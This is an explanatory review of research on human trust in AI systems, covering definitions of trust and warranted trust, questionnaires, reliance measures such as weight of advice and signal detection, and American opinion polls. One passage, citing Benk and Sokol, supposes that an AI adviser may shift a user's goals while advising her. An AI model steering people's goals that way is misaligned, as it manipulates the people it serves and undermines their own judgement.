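# Explanation, verification and justified trust in AI systems

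## Trust, trustworthiness and the evidence between them

Psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists study trust in artificial intelligence (AI): when and why people depend on AI systems, and whether they should. How much people trust a system is separate from how much it deserves their trust, so people can come to trust a system more when it hasn't improved, or trust it just as much after it has become worse.

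Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether a new painkiller is safe with her blood-pressure tablets. The answer arrives in two seconds, in short, clear paragraphs, and she takes the painkiller. If asked why she believed it, she might mention the calm tone, the tidy layout, or her sense that a computer has no reason to lie to her. None of these is evidence of how often the chatbot is right about drugs.

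The woman is invented, but her reasons are ordinary. Boyd (2024), a philosopher, similarly guesses that people who believe conspiracy theories may turn to a chatbot because it looks neutral, since they tend to think that other people are misleading them. He points out that a chatbot is only as neutral as the material it draws on. Tec de Monterrey's *Should we trust AI* quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who finds it "interesting" that people trust his company's ChatGPT so highly, given that AI hallucinates (produces falsehoods that look like facts). Chatbots like ChatGPT run on language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict which text comes next.

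### Trust and reliance

Most researchers start from a definition of trust that was written about managers and employees. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as "the willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". The first party expects the second to do something that matters to the first, and is willing to be vulnerable whether or not it can monitor or control the second.

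Trust differs from prediction and cooperation mainly because it involves vulnerability. Someone who trusts has something to lose and is willing to risk it. An employee can predict that her boss will punish whoever brings him bad news, but that gives her no reason to trust him with it. She can also cooperate with a colleague she distrusts if she knows that a manager will punish him for letting her down.

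In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See applied the idea to autopilots, ship navigation and industrial control. They define trust as the attitude that an agent, which may be a machine, will help a person achieve her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she is vulnerable. The two definitions can be combined into a workable one for AI, in which trust is a user's willingness to be vulnerable to what a system does, in the belief that it will do what she expects.

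Reliance is the observable act of following the system's output or handing it a task. Lee and See connect trust and reliance through a chain borrowed from social psychology: beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour unless circumstances interfere, as they often do. An operator may trust an automatic controller but not use it, because there is no time to switch it on or because doing so takes more effort than it saves. Another may distrust the controller but use it anyway because there is no alternative.

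People's reported trust in a system can differ from their willingness to follow its advice. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) recounts a 1994 study in which Bauhs and Cooke gave people information about an expert system. The information brought users' confidence closer to the system's real reliability but barely changed their willingness to take its advice. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) describes a cross-cultural study, still a preprint, whose participants reported trusting AI moral advisers less than human ones but shifted their own judgements about equally for both. Questionnaires and records of behaviour are therefore not safe substitutes for each other. The literature has often treated them as interchangeable, and Mehrotra and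 colleagues found no agreed definition of "appropriate trust" in it.

### The contract account

A user's trust in a system is distinct from the system's trustworthiness, which is its actual capacity to do what someone expects of it, whatever anyone believes. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg, 2020) is the most careful attempt to connect the two.

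Their account begins with risk. A loan officer who uses an AI credit score can trust it only if she thinks that a wrong score is possible and would be bad for her. Under this account, trust does not apply when the user has nothing at stake, so many experiments that ask people whether they trust a model on a trivial task do not measure trust.

Saying that the loan officer trusts the system is incomplete without saying what the officer trusts it to do. Jacovi and Miller hold that all trust in AI is trust in a contract, by which they mean any commitment, stated or implied, that the user believes the system will meet. The contract could be accuracy, privacy, or equal treatment of men and women.

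Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question about loan applicants correctly half the time, no better than a coin toss, but does well on one group of applicants and badly on another. If an explanation of its behaviour reveals this pattern, a loan officer can tell when to follow the model, even though its overall accuracy has not changed. The model cannot fulfil a contract to be right in general, but it can fulfil one to be right more often than not about applicants in the first group.

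A system is trustworthy to a contract if it can keep the contract. A user's trust is warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it. One can test this by changing the system's ability to keep the contract and checking whether the user's trust changes too. If it does not, the trust is unwarranted.

Jacovi and Miller illustrate this with a polished interface. A company with a large budget tends to build both a better model and a better-looking interface, but the interface's looks do not make the predictions good. If someone secretly damaged the model and left the interface alone, a user whose trust came from the interface would go on trusting the model. They cite a 2018 study by Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues in which an interface could raise doctors' confidence in a clinical tool without significantly raising their accuracy.

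Researchers can use the definition to design an experiment. They measure users' trust, make the model worse (or improve it, or replace it with one that is always right), and measure trust again. The size of the change indicates how much of the trust was warranted. Jacovi and Miller describe this kind of evaluation as underdeveloped.

### Right by luck

Trust can also be graded by its calibration, an older standard that is easier to measure. Lee and See call trust calibrated when its level corresponds to what the system can do. Jacovi and Miller, like a number of later writers, treat "calibrated" as roughly another word for "warranted". This is a mistake, or at least loses a distinction, because trust can be one without being the other.

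The trust that the woman with the tablets places in her chatbot could be calibrated but unwarranted. The chatbot might be right about drug combinations nine times in ten, and she might be about 90 per cent confident in its answers because the layout reminds her of her hospital's leaflets. Her confidence would then match its accuracy only by luck. If the operator swapped in a cheaper model that was right six times in ten but kept the layout, her confidence would stay the same and her trust would no longer be calibrated. Her trust was already unwarranted before the swap, but comparing her confidence with the chatbot's record up to then could not have revealed this.

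The causal test also has a real limitation for a product that its operator can replace overnight, because the warrant it establishes is only as current as the latest evidence. Suppose that she trusts the chatbot because an independent laboratory tested it last spring and published a good score. The chatbot's ability produced the score and the score produced her trust, so her trust looks warranted. But if the operator swaps the model tonight, her trust will not change until somebody repeats the test.

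Jacovi and Miller distinguish two sources of warranted trust. Extrinsic trust comes from behaviour, as when a patient trusts a doctor with a long history of correct diagnoses. For an AI system, the evidence might be its record in use, its results on a set of test questions or an expert's opinion. Intrinsic trust comes from seeing how the system reasons and finding the reasoning sound. The user must understand the process that actually produced the output and must already have some idea of what good reasoning on the matter looks like, so a layperson will not gain intrinsic trust in a specialist's tool, however simple its workings are.

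There are two possible ways to see how a language model works. Many models write a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, which is intermediate text before the answer. Every model also computes activations, the internal numbers it uses to turn a question into a reply, and researchers try to read particular properties from them. Anyone can read the trace, which is a great advantage, but it may not report the process that produced the answer, and intrinsic trust depends on whether it does.

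### Four combinations and a missing element

Trust and trustworthiness vary separately, so they can combine in four ways. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (Haritz, Krone and Liebig, 2026) sets out these combinations as a "trust matrix".

People may trust a trustworthy system, though as the hospital leaflets show, they may do so for bad reasons. They may also trust an untrustworthy one. Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose automated navigation failed. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025) describes a similar case of misplaced trust in a person, Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for over 20 years without any medical qualification. Her patients very likely trusted her, because they did not know she was unqualified.

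People also reject trustworthy systems. Some paper mill operators refused automated controllers and so gave up whatever benefit the controllers would have brought. Durán and Pozzi point out that people do the same to each other when prejudice about a speaker's race or gender leads them to discount honest and competent testimony.

In the last combination, the system is untrustworthy and nobody trusts it. This is a good outcome. For example, the woman might know that the chatbot is bad at drug combinations and ask a pharmacist instead. Jacovi and Miller argue that distrust is desirable when a system's incapacity causes it, and that such distrust lets people use an imperfect system.

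The same person can be in three boxes at once with the same chatbot, depending on whether she is asking for a recipe, a dosage or a court case. Jacovi and Miller quote a similar example from the psychologist Robert Hoffman, who trusted his word processor with simple documents but confidently expected it to crash on long ones.

The matrix does not show whether people can tell which box they are in. Alemi's patients had no way to see into her past, and a false degree looks much like a real one to a patient. They needed a doctor whose trustworthiness was demonstrable, meaning that someone other than the interested party could check the evidence for it. In AI, the interested party is the developer. Durán and Pozzi, following Margit Sutrop, describe trustworthiness itself as what makes someone "demonstrably worthy of trust". This definition makes evidence part of trustworthiness, but the two are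 better kept apart, because a system can keep its contracts even when nobody can show that it does.

Privacy is the clearest example. Suppose an operator promises never to pass on a user's conversations and always keeps that promise. The assistant's answers can't confirm this, because the promise concerns what happens elsewhere. To know whether the promise was kept, someone would need access to inspect the system and its operator, for instance through an audit.

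A test of behaviour supports trust only if its questions resemble those the system will face in use, its answer key is correct, conditions do not change, and the score measures whether the system fulfils the contract. The last condition is hard to meet. For example, fairness has several formal measures, each of which captures part of what people mean by the word, and no system can satisfy all of them together.

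Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, note that measuring trust calibration requires a way to determine whether the AI's output was correct. They imagine a hiker at a fork in the trail with a storm coming, whose tool recommends the left path as the shorter one. The left path is shorter, but it has no trees, and the hiker slips in the rain and injures her head. The recommendation was correct about distance, but whether it was correct about what to do has no clear answer. Benk and Sokol conclude that researchers have extended trust calibration from well-defined problems, where it makes sense, to open-ended ones, where it does not.

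They are right about open-ended questions, though perhaps for a stronger reason than missing evidence. They observe that an AI system may change a user's goals while it advises her. If it does, it becomes unclear what the contract was, and there may be no fact about whether the system was trustworthy. But most advice also contains narrower claims that can be checked. Somebody who asks an assistant whether to move to another city cannot verify its advice about the move, but can check what it says about rents.

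A person who withholds trust from a sound system that nobody can check falls in the "undertrust" box, even though she has responded sensibly to the evidence available. She needs better evidence, and encouraging her to be more trusting would be misplaced.

### Whether anyone can trust a machine

Many philosophers think the idea of trusting a machine is confused. Their argument usually starts from Annette Baier's observation that we feel disappointed when something we merely rely on fails, but betrayed when someone we trust fails us. It makes no sense to feel betrayed by a lamp. Durán and Pozzi summarise the usual account of trust as reliance plus an "extra factor", such as goodwill, commitment or responsibility. On this view, AI systems have none of these, so we can only rely on them. Pedeferri (2021), in *In AI We Trust*, reports that Mark Ryan thinks trust does not apply to AI and that we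 should stop talking about "trustworthy AI".

In *AI and Trust*, the security writer Schneier argues that we confuse two meanings of "trust". You might trust a friend to deliver a package across town because of her morals and reputation, whereas you trust the Post Office to do it because laws and technologies make it reliable. Treating a service as a friend is a category error, and Schneier thinks we make it all the time.

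Everett and colleagues reply that, rightly or wrongly, people do treat AI as something to trust. They cite a preprint whose participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". This shows that the attitude is real and worth studying, but not that it makes sense. A critic such as Schneier can answer that this widespread mistake is what worries him.

A better reply is to ask what "trust" requires. Mayer and colleagues' definition requires only that the trusting party *perceive* the other as acting with volition. Jacovi and Miller go further and define a system's trustworthiness by its capability alone, locating any real intent in the developer. Durán and Pozzi's survey includes similar accounts. For Andrea Ferrario and his co-authors, trusting an AI means relying on it without monitoring it. For Philip Nickel, it means granting the system some discretion while holding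 its designers to the normative expectations. These accounts all make sense without requiring the machine to have feelings.

The reply succeeds, but anyone who accepts it must concede a good deal. If trust in a machine involves no goodwill on the machine's part, only the people behind it can betray anyone. A critic who prefers the word "reliance" to "trust" must still distinguish a user who depends on the chatbot because of its layout from one who depends on it because of its record. The dispute therefore matters less for whether trust is warranted than for who must answer when things go wrong. The contract account offers least on this second question, because Jacovi and Miller treat trust in the developer as trust between people, held indirectly, and exclude it from their model. That exclusion is uncomfortable for an assistant that a company can alter at will.

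### Explanation against trust

*Attitudinal Tensions in the Joint Pursuit of Explainable and Trusted AI*, a paper in the journal *Minds and Machines*, argues that explainability and trust are in tension, although AI systems are often expected to explain themselves so that people will trust them. For example, a clinician might use software that recommends prescriptions and gives reasons. The reasons can improve her decisions only if she reads them critically. But the paper adopts the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's view that trusting the software means putting questions about its reliability out of mind. On this view, she cannot both trust the software and keep evaluating its reasons, and if she trusts it she will stop reading them.

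The argument depends heavily on Nguyen's view of trust. Mayer and colleagues define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable irrespective of the ability to monitor. This is weaker than Nguyen's view, because someone can be willing to go without checking and still check now and then. On their definition, a patient who asks her surgeon pointed questions before the operation may trust him completely.

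Another reply is that a user can alternate between the two attitudes, first examining the system and then trusting it. Ferrario and Michele Loi hold that an explanation fosters trust when it justifies the belief that the system is trustworthy and so helps the user rely on it without monitoring it. *Attitudinal Tensions* accepts that this is possible but asks what happens afterwards. The clinician was supposed to be a safeguard, and she cannot serve as one once she has stopped checking the system. Alternating helps only if something prompts her to check again, and nothing may do so if the system has become worse without obvious signs.

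The best solution, which the paper itself suggests, is for someone with the time and training to study the explanations and for someone else to rely on the result, much as passengers ride in lifts that engineers have inspected. Jacovi and Miller allow for this when they list expert opinion among the sources of extrinsic trust. But this changes what the user needs. The woman with the painkiller needs some reason to believe that a person who can tell good answers about drugs from bad ones has examined the chatbot since the operator last changed it. An account of how the chatbot reached its answer would do little for her.

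## Measuring one person's trust

A researcher who wants to know whether someone's trust would change if the system changed first needs a way to measure trust. Most researchers use a questionnaire. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that 89 per cent of publications on trust in AI do so. Other researchers record what people do with a system's advice. This measures reliance, though many papers call it trust.

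### Questionnaires

Jian, Bisantz and Drury published the most popular questionnaire in 2000, before today's AI existed. It grew out of a project that Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998) reported to the United States Air Force in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*. People rate twelve statements about a system, such as "I am confident in the system" and "The system is deceptive", from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Seven express trust and five express distrust.

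The scale has less evidence behind it than its popularity suggests. Its developers tested single words connected with trust, sorted them into clusters, and then wrote the twelve statements. Expert reviewers for the HRI Scale Database, a catalogue of questionnaires for research on robots, point out that the developers did not report how they derived the statements from the words. It is unclear whether the developers tested the statements.

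Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one scale, because people who scored high on one tended to score low on the other. Researchers who follow them reverse the five distrust ratings and average all twelve. Someone with no opinion who answers 4 throughout then scores 4, while someone who finds the system both dependable and deceptive and answers 6 throughout scores about 4.3. These scores are almost the same, even though the second person's opinion is plausible, since a chatbot can be excellent at grammar and still invent court cases.

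Scharowski and colleagues tested the scale on 1,485 people, who watched a trustworthy or an untrustworthy AI at work and then rated it. A statistical model with separate dimensions for trust and distrust fitted the answers acceptably, while one with a single trust dimension fitted them poorly, so researchers who use the scale should probably report two scores. But people may not have two separate attitudes. All the trust statements are favourable and all the distrust statements are unfavourable, so the two dimensions may only reflect a difference in how people respond to praise and to criticism.

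Researchers also often alter the questionnaires they borrow, for example by replacing "the system" with "the artificial intelligence". Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications do so. People judge a technology differently under different names, but few researchers check whether the altered questionnaire still works.

*Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, another validation of the Jian scale, is more encouraging. It reports that people gave higher scores to AI applications described as performing well or having integrity. Its other checks had mixed results. People who generally trust machines should score higher on the scale. They did so for every application in one of the two studies, but in the other they did so consistently only when the system performed well.

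Newer questionnaires divide trust into parts. Körber's scale, which the HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025) reproduces, has 19 statements, including "The system works reliably", "The developers are trustworthy" and "I already know similar systems". *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, a review of such scales, lists its five parts: reliability, familiarity, understanding, the developers' intentions, and trust itself. The separate scores are useful, particularly the one about developers, whom the contract account leaves out. The total is harder to defend, because knowing similar systems can raise it but isn't evidence that a user trusts this one more.

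The same review describes a scale on which people estimate the percentage of the time that a robot will do certain things. These estimates can be compared directly with how the robot actually performs, whereas a score of 5.2 on a 1-to-7 scale cannot. If a user expects a system to be right 90 per cent of the time and it is right 70 per cent of the time, her expectation is 20 percentage points too high.

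Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, used percentages alongside a questionnaire written for AI. They showed 418 people in the United Kingdom 15 predictions from a program that looks for skin cancer in photographs. For each prediction, people rated from 0 to 100 their trust in it, its trustworthiness, and its accuracy. The three ratings rose and fell together so closely that they were almost interchangeable, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.93 (the maximum is 1).

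So ordinary people may not draw the distinctions that researchers' definitions depend on. Or the task may have given them little reason to, because the moles belonged to strangers and nobody in the study stood to lose anything from a wrong diagnosis. Without vulnerability, "trust" may mean no more than how likely the prediction is to be right.

### Agreement, switching and weight of advice

To measure reliance, researchers usually have people answer a question, show them the AI's advice, and let them answer again. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance and found that 20 used this procedure. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, write out the two simplest measures that it allows:

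agreement rate = final answers that match the advice ÷ all final answers

switching rate = answers changed to match the advice ÷ first answers that differed from the advice

The agreement rate includes coincidental agreement. A doctor who never looks at her diagnostic software but reaches the same diagnosis in 85 cases out of 100 has an agreement rate of 85 per cent. Her switching rate is zero, which better reflects how little she relies on the software. But neither measure depends on whether the advice was right, so a company could raise both by making a bad system more persuasive.

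When the answer is a number, people can follow advice part of the way. Weight of advice measures how far they go:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

Suppose a tenant guesses that a flat should cost 1,000 a month, an assistant tells him 1,400, and he settles on 1,100. He moved 100 of the 400 between his guess and the advice, so the weight he gave the advice is 0.25. The weight would be 0 if he ignored the advice and 1 if he adopted it.

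The measure is unreliable when the first answer is close to the advice. If the tenant had begun at 1,390 and settled on 1,350, the weight would be −4, although he barely changed his mind. If he had begun at 1,400, the weight would be undefined, because the formula would divide by zero. Like the other two measures, it also doesn't account for whether the advice is correct. If the flat is really worth 1,050, a weight of 0.25 was already too high.

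Asking people for a first answer may also distort the measurement. Ventura and colleagues cite evidence that people overrely less when they must commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. Participants may therefore be more careful in the experiment than at home, where many of them consult a chatbot because they have no answer of their own.

### The pair proposed by Schemmer and his co-authors

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, bring the correctness of the advice into the measurement. They count only the cases in which the person and the AI disagree at first and one of them is right. They then calculate two rates:

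relative AI reliance = switches to right advice ÷ cases where the person was wrong and the advice was right

relative self-reliance = right answers kept ÷ cases where the person was right and the advice was wrong

Someone who always knew whom to believe would score 1 on both measures, while someone who always followed the AI would score 1 on the first and 0 on the second.

The older approach counts a person as overrelying if she was wrong, received the same wrong advice, and stayed wrong, even though the advice may have made no difference to her. Leaving out the cases of initial agreement avoids this error. But agreement may also affect her a great deal, and the pair of rates can't detect this. For example, a person who is inclined to look something up may not bother once a chatbot has agreed with her.

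Schemmer and colleagues tried the measures on 199 people who had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. The AI's overall accuracy was 86 per cent, but the researchers chose the 16 reviews so that it was right on half of them. One group saw only the AI's verdict, while the other also saw the words that had influenced it highlighted in the text.

| | Verdict only | Verdict and highlighted words |
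|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Relative self-reliance | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Stated trust (1 to 7) | 4.45 | 4.40 |
| Accuracy before advice | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy after advice | 53.9% | 56.3% |

The 72 per cent in the first column is doubtful evidence for Schemmer and colleagues' view that people could largely recognise wrong advice. People kept their right answers 72 per cent of the time, so they gave them up for wrong advice 28 per cent of the time. They switched to right advice 30 per cent of the time. People who switch about equally often in both cases are mostly sticking to their first answer, not recognising which advice is wrong. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) likewise note that people in earlier experiments often failed to tell correct advice from wrong advice.

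Each rate is thus easy to misread without the other. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024), a study of advice from language models, combines them by dividing the rate at which people follow right advice by the rate at which they follow wrong advice. A ratio of 1 means that people can't tell right advice from wrong. The hotel-review groups have ratios of about 1.05 and 1.27.

But the ratio is misleadingly high for people who accept almost no advice. Someone who follows 2 per cent of right advice and 1 per cent of wrong advice gets a ratio of 2. Someone who follows 90 per cent of right advice and 50 per cent of wrong advice judges far more of the advice correctly, but gets a ratio of only 1.8.

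### Signal detection

Signal detection theory offers a better way to combine the two rates. It began with radar operators, who had to decide whether a blip was an aircraft or noise. An operator may raise many false alarms because he can't tell aircraft from noise, or because he would rather be wrong ten times than miss one bomber. The theory gives separate measures of his ability to distinguish the two and his willingness to report an aircraft when unsure.

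A user who judges an AI's answers is in a similar position. Suppose that each answer strikes her as more or less plausible, that right answers strike her as more plausible on average, and that she accepts any answer above some threshold. Let H be the share of right answers that she accepts and F the share of wrong answers that she accepts. Then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] ÷ 2

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1, and z(0.16) is about −1. The first quantity, d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance, in standard deviations, between the plausibility of right answers and that of wrong ones. It is 0 for someone who can't tell them apart. The second, c, is the position of her threshold. It is negative if she leans towards accepting answers and positive if she leans towards rejecting them.

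Suppose a company tests two interfaces for the same model, each with 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones. Users of interface A accept 90 of the right answers and 70 of the wrong ones. Users of interface B accept 75 of the right answers and 45 of the wrong ones. A judgement is correct when a user accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one.

| | Interface A | Interface B |
|---|---|---|
| All answers accepted | 80% | 60% |
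| Correct judgements | 60% | 65% |
| d′ | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| c | −0.90 | −0.27 |

A's users make more mistakes, but a company that measured only acceptance would choose A, and might announce that A had increased trust by a third. The last two rows show that the mistakes come mainly from A's users being much more willing to accept any answer, since the two groups are almost equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones. If A's users raised their threshold for accepting answers until c was 0, they would judge nearly 65 per cent of the answers correctly without getting any better at telling right and wrong answers apart.

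B did better on this test but may not be the better interface in practice, because half the test answers were wrong and a real system may be right far more often. If 180 of the 200 answers were right and people accepted the same shares of right and wrong answers as before, A's users would judge 84 per cent correctly and B's only 73 per cent. Accepting every answer would give 90 per cent. With these acceptance rates, A is better whenever the system is right more than 62.5 per cent of the time. The best threshold depends on how often the system is right and how much harm each kind of mistake does, and d′ and c measure neither.

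The formulas also assume bell-shaped curves of equal width, and they break down if users accept every right answer, because z(1) is infinite. More importantly, d′ reflects what users already know. A pharmacist will have a higher d′ than a layperson on questions about drugs, whatever the interface, so comparing interfaces makes sense only with similar people and similar questions.

One can also apply the theory roughly to the hotel reviews. Because there are only two possible verdicts, the rates of switching to right and to wrong advice can serve as H and F. The group that saw only the verdict has a d′ of about 0.04 and a c of 0.56, while the group that saw highlighted words has a d′ of about 0.23 and a c of 0.40. The highlighting seems to have made people slightly better at telling good advice from bad and also more willing to switch. These figures come from group averages and are quite uncertain,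 so they don't establish much, but they make it harder to count 72 per cent self-reliance as a success.

### Reliance loss and discrimination loss

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) begins with two findings that seem to conflict. People who work with an AI often do better than they would alone but worse than the AI would alone, which suggests that they should follow it more. But many researchers who examine the mistakes find that people mostly go wrong by accepting bad advice, which suggests that they should follow it less.

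Guo and colleagues distinguish how often a person should follow an AI from when she should follow it. They define her reliance level as the share of disagreements in which she goes with the AI. They then compare her results with those of an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and must choose between her answer and the AI's.

An invented case shows how this works. A pharmacy student and a chatbot disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions about drugs, so that exactly one of them is right each time. Sixty of the questions concern common drugs, on which the chatbot has a 90 per cent chance of being right. Forty concern rare drugs, on which its chance is 20 per cent. The calculation needs four scores:

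- Always following the chatbot would give 62 right answers, and never following it would give 38. The better of these, 62, is the *baseline*.
- Following it on the common drugs and ignoring it on the rare ones would give 86. This is the *benchmark*, R. The student can gain at most 24 answers over the baseline, and this gain is Δ.
- The student actually follows the chatbot 70 times, which is ten times too many. The best anyone could do while following it 70 times is 80. Call this Rᵐ.
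- She follows it on 50 of the common drugs and 20 of the rare ones, which gives her 66. Call this B.

Her total shortfall is 20 answers, and it has two parts:

reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) ÷ Δ = (86 − 80) ÷ 24 = 25%

discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) ÷ Δ = (80 − 66) ÷ 24 = 58%

The student does overrely on the chatbot, but persuading her to trust it less would recover at most six answers, while teaching her that it is bad at rare drugs could recover all 20.

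Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed an experiment by Gagan Bansal and colleagues. In that experiment, people answered law-school entrance test questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal's team had suspected that explanations made people rely on the AI too much. People did follow it too often, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from choosing the wrong questions on which to follow it.

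In another experiment, by Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan, the task was again to spot fake hotel reviews, but the AI was much better at it than the participants. Even the ideal decision-maker gained almost nothing from adding the participants' opinions to the AI's. No interface could have made people and AI together much better than the AI alone, so the experiment was poorly suited to detecting such an effect.

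This is the best of the measures described here for deciding what to fix. It can also count some mistakes as worse than others, which matters for drugs because an unnecessary call to the pharmacist does less harm than a missed interaction. The benchmark is hard to calculate, because each case in a real experiment is different and nobody knows that the AI has a 90 per cent chance of being right on one and a 20 per cent chance on another. Guo and colleagues' main analysis gets round this by letting the ideal decision-maker learn from the same cases used to score it, so in effect it knows the answers in advance. This exaggerates how much real people lose through poor discrimination, though a coarser and more conservative estimate led to the same conclusions.

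Benk and Sokol raise their objection about open-ended questions against this framework too, and it applies equally to signal detection and Schemmer's pair, which also need an answer key. Raees and Papangelis make the related complaint that measures across the field suit tasks in which people accept or reject an answer. Someone who asks a language model for a draft letter may keep the opening, rewrite the middle and delete the rest, which makes it hard to say what her switching rate would be.

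### When stated trust and behaviour diverge

Lai and Tan measured people's trust by how often they accepted the AI's advice. This measure is common but flawed, as Schemmer's experiment shows. People who saw highlighted words were about nine percentage points more willing to switch to correct advice than the other group, but the two groups' stated trust was practically identical. In Bauhs and Cooke's 1994 study, by contrast, people's beliefs changed but their behaviour hardly did.

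The difference in Schemmer's experiment was only just statistically significant, so it is weak evidence on its own. But there are good reasons to expect such results. The participants rated four statements about trust, including "I trust the AI to keep my best interests in mind". Highlighting words in a hotel review offers no evidence about that. The statements also concern the AI in general, and participants rated them once, after the last review, whereas they decided separately for each review whether to switch. An explanation can convince someone that a particular review is fake without changing her opinion of the system.

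The two kinds of measure also give different results for people who follow advice reluctantly. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of a bank customer who doesn't trust his adviser but decides that following the advice is still his best option. He would count as trusting if trust were measured by switching rate, but not if it were measured by questionnaire.

A warning can also change how people rate individual predictions without changing their answers to a general trust questionnaire. Ventura and colleagues showed one group of participants examples in which just rotating or blurring a photograph greatly changed the program's prediction, and showed another group no examples. The groups rated individual predictions differently, but their answers to the general questionnaire did not differ once the researchers had adjusted for differences that existed before the experiment. Researchers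 using only the questionnaire would have missed the warning's effect.

Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of their 22 experiments collected ratings such as trust or confidence alongside behaviour, and they warn that high ratings do not show that people rely on a system appropriately. The ratings are still worth collecting because a user who follows an assistant reluctantly and one who follows it gladly could have the same switching rate. The reluctant user will probably leave as soon as an alternative appears, while the other may not even look for one.

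### Changing the system to see whether trust follows

Jacovi and Miller's test of warranted trust is to make the system better or worse and measure trust again. Benk and Sokol point out that researchers typically change the system but measure *reliance* instead. Trust and reliance easily diverge, so researchers should measure both.

The validation study of the Jian scale comes close to this test, since people gave higher scores to systems described as better. The result shows that the scale can register a difference people have been told about, but users of a real system get no description when the model changes, and the study doesn't show that they would notice the difference.

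Ventura and colleagues' experiment is closer to real use. Each participant saw one of five sets of 15 predictions, and the program did better on some sets than others. If people's trust had followed the program's performance, it should have differed between the sets. The set people saw explained 6.4 per cent of the variation in their ratings of individual predictions, and only 0.2 per cent of the variation in their questionnaire scores.

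The participants had no way to match their trust to the program's accuracy, so this result doesn't establish that hardly any of the trust they reported on the questionnaire was warranted. They never learned which predictions were correct. They saw a photograph, two scores and a coloured map of the pixels that mattered most to the program, and a layperson can't tell from these whether a mole is cancerous. The same problem would affect people who use such an app at home, which is worrying.

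Ventura and colleagues are more optimistic, inferring that people noticed differences in quality. They also calculated the gap between each person's ratings and the program's measured performance, and found that the set explained much more of the variation in this gap, about 31 per cent for the ratings of individual predictions. The inference is weak because the gap can change with the program's performance even if the ratings stay the same. If everyone rated every prediction at 70, the gap would still be larger for a set on which the program was right half the time than for one on which it was right three-quarters of the time.

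Even with feedback, small changes in a model's accuracy are hard to detect. Suppose an operator replaces a model that is right 95 per cent of the time with one that is right 93 per cent of the time. Over 15 questions, a user would see an average of 0.75 errors with the old model and 1.05 with the new one. Even an attentive user could not notice this difference. If a user's trust stays the same in such an experiment, she may be ignoring the evidence, or she may have seen too little of it. Experimenters can distinguish these explanations only by making large changes and giving people enough time to discover them.

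If users trust a worse model less, that result can mislead too, because they may be reacting only to its clumsier sentences. To rule this out, researchers would have to vary the model and its presentation separately. For the woman with the painkiller, they might build four versions of her chatbot, using a good model and a poor one, each with and without the layout that reminds her of her hospital's leaflets. They would also edit all the answers into the same calm prose. If her trust varied with the layout and not with the model, it would be unwarranted.

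If her trust varied with the model, we would still need to measure by how much. Suppose that the good model is right 90 per cent of the time and the poor one 60 per cent, but she expects them to be right 90 and 85 per cent of the time. She correctly trusts the poor model less, but the difference in her trust is only a sixth of the difference in accuracy. She passes the causal test in a weak sense, but would still take a good deal of bad advice.

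## What public surveys of trust show

Pollsters usually ask the public only one or two questions about trust in AI, whereas psychologists' questionnaires contain a dozen or more. The pollsters' questions are cruder, but their samples are more representative of the population. Recent American polls suggest that more people are using AI, but the share who trust the information it provides remains about as low as before.

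The clearest figures come from the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone survey of 1,397 American adults conducted between 19 and 23 March 2026. Interviewers asked how much of the time people thought they could trust information generated by AI. Three per cent answered almost all of the time, 18 per cent most of the time, 49 per cent only some of the time, and 27 per cent hardly ever. The first two answers total 21 per cent, compared with 22 per cent in April 2025. Over the same period, the share who had used AI to research topics they were curious about rose from 37 to 51 per cent.

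Chetan Jaiswal, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, calls this contradiction between use and trust "striking". A year earlier, when the trust figures were almost the same, the pollsters called the public's scepticism "reassuring", according to The Hill's *Many Americans share mistrust of artificial intelligence*. Low trust is reassuring only if AI often gets things wrong, and the poll did not measure how often it does.

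### Outputs, companies and regulators

Polls on "trust in AI" ask about quite different things. Besides Quinnipiac, the main American ones are:

- NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), from a research organisation at the University of Chicago, which surveyed 1,090 adults on 7–9 November 2025.
- Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, who surveyed 5,119 adults for the Pew Research Center on 17–23 February 2026.
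- A later Pew survey of 3,488 adults on 22–28 June, which Pew Research Center (2026) describes.
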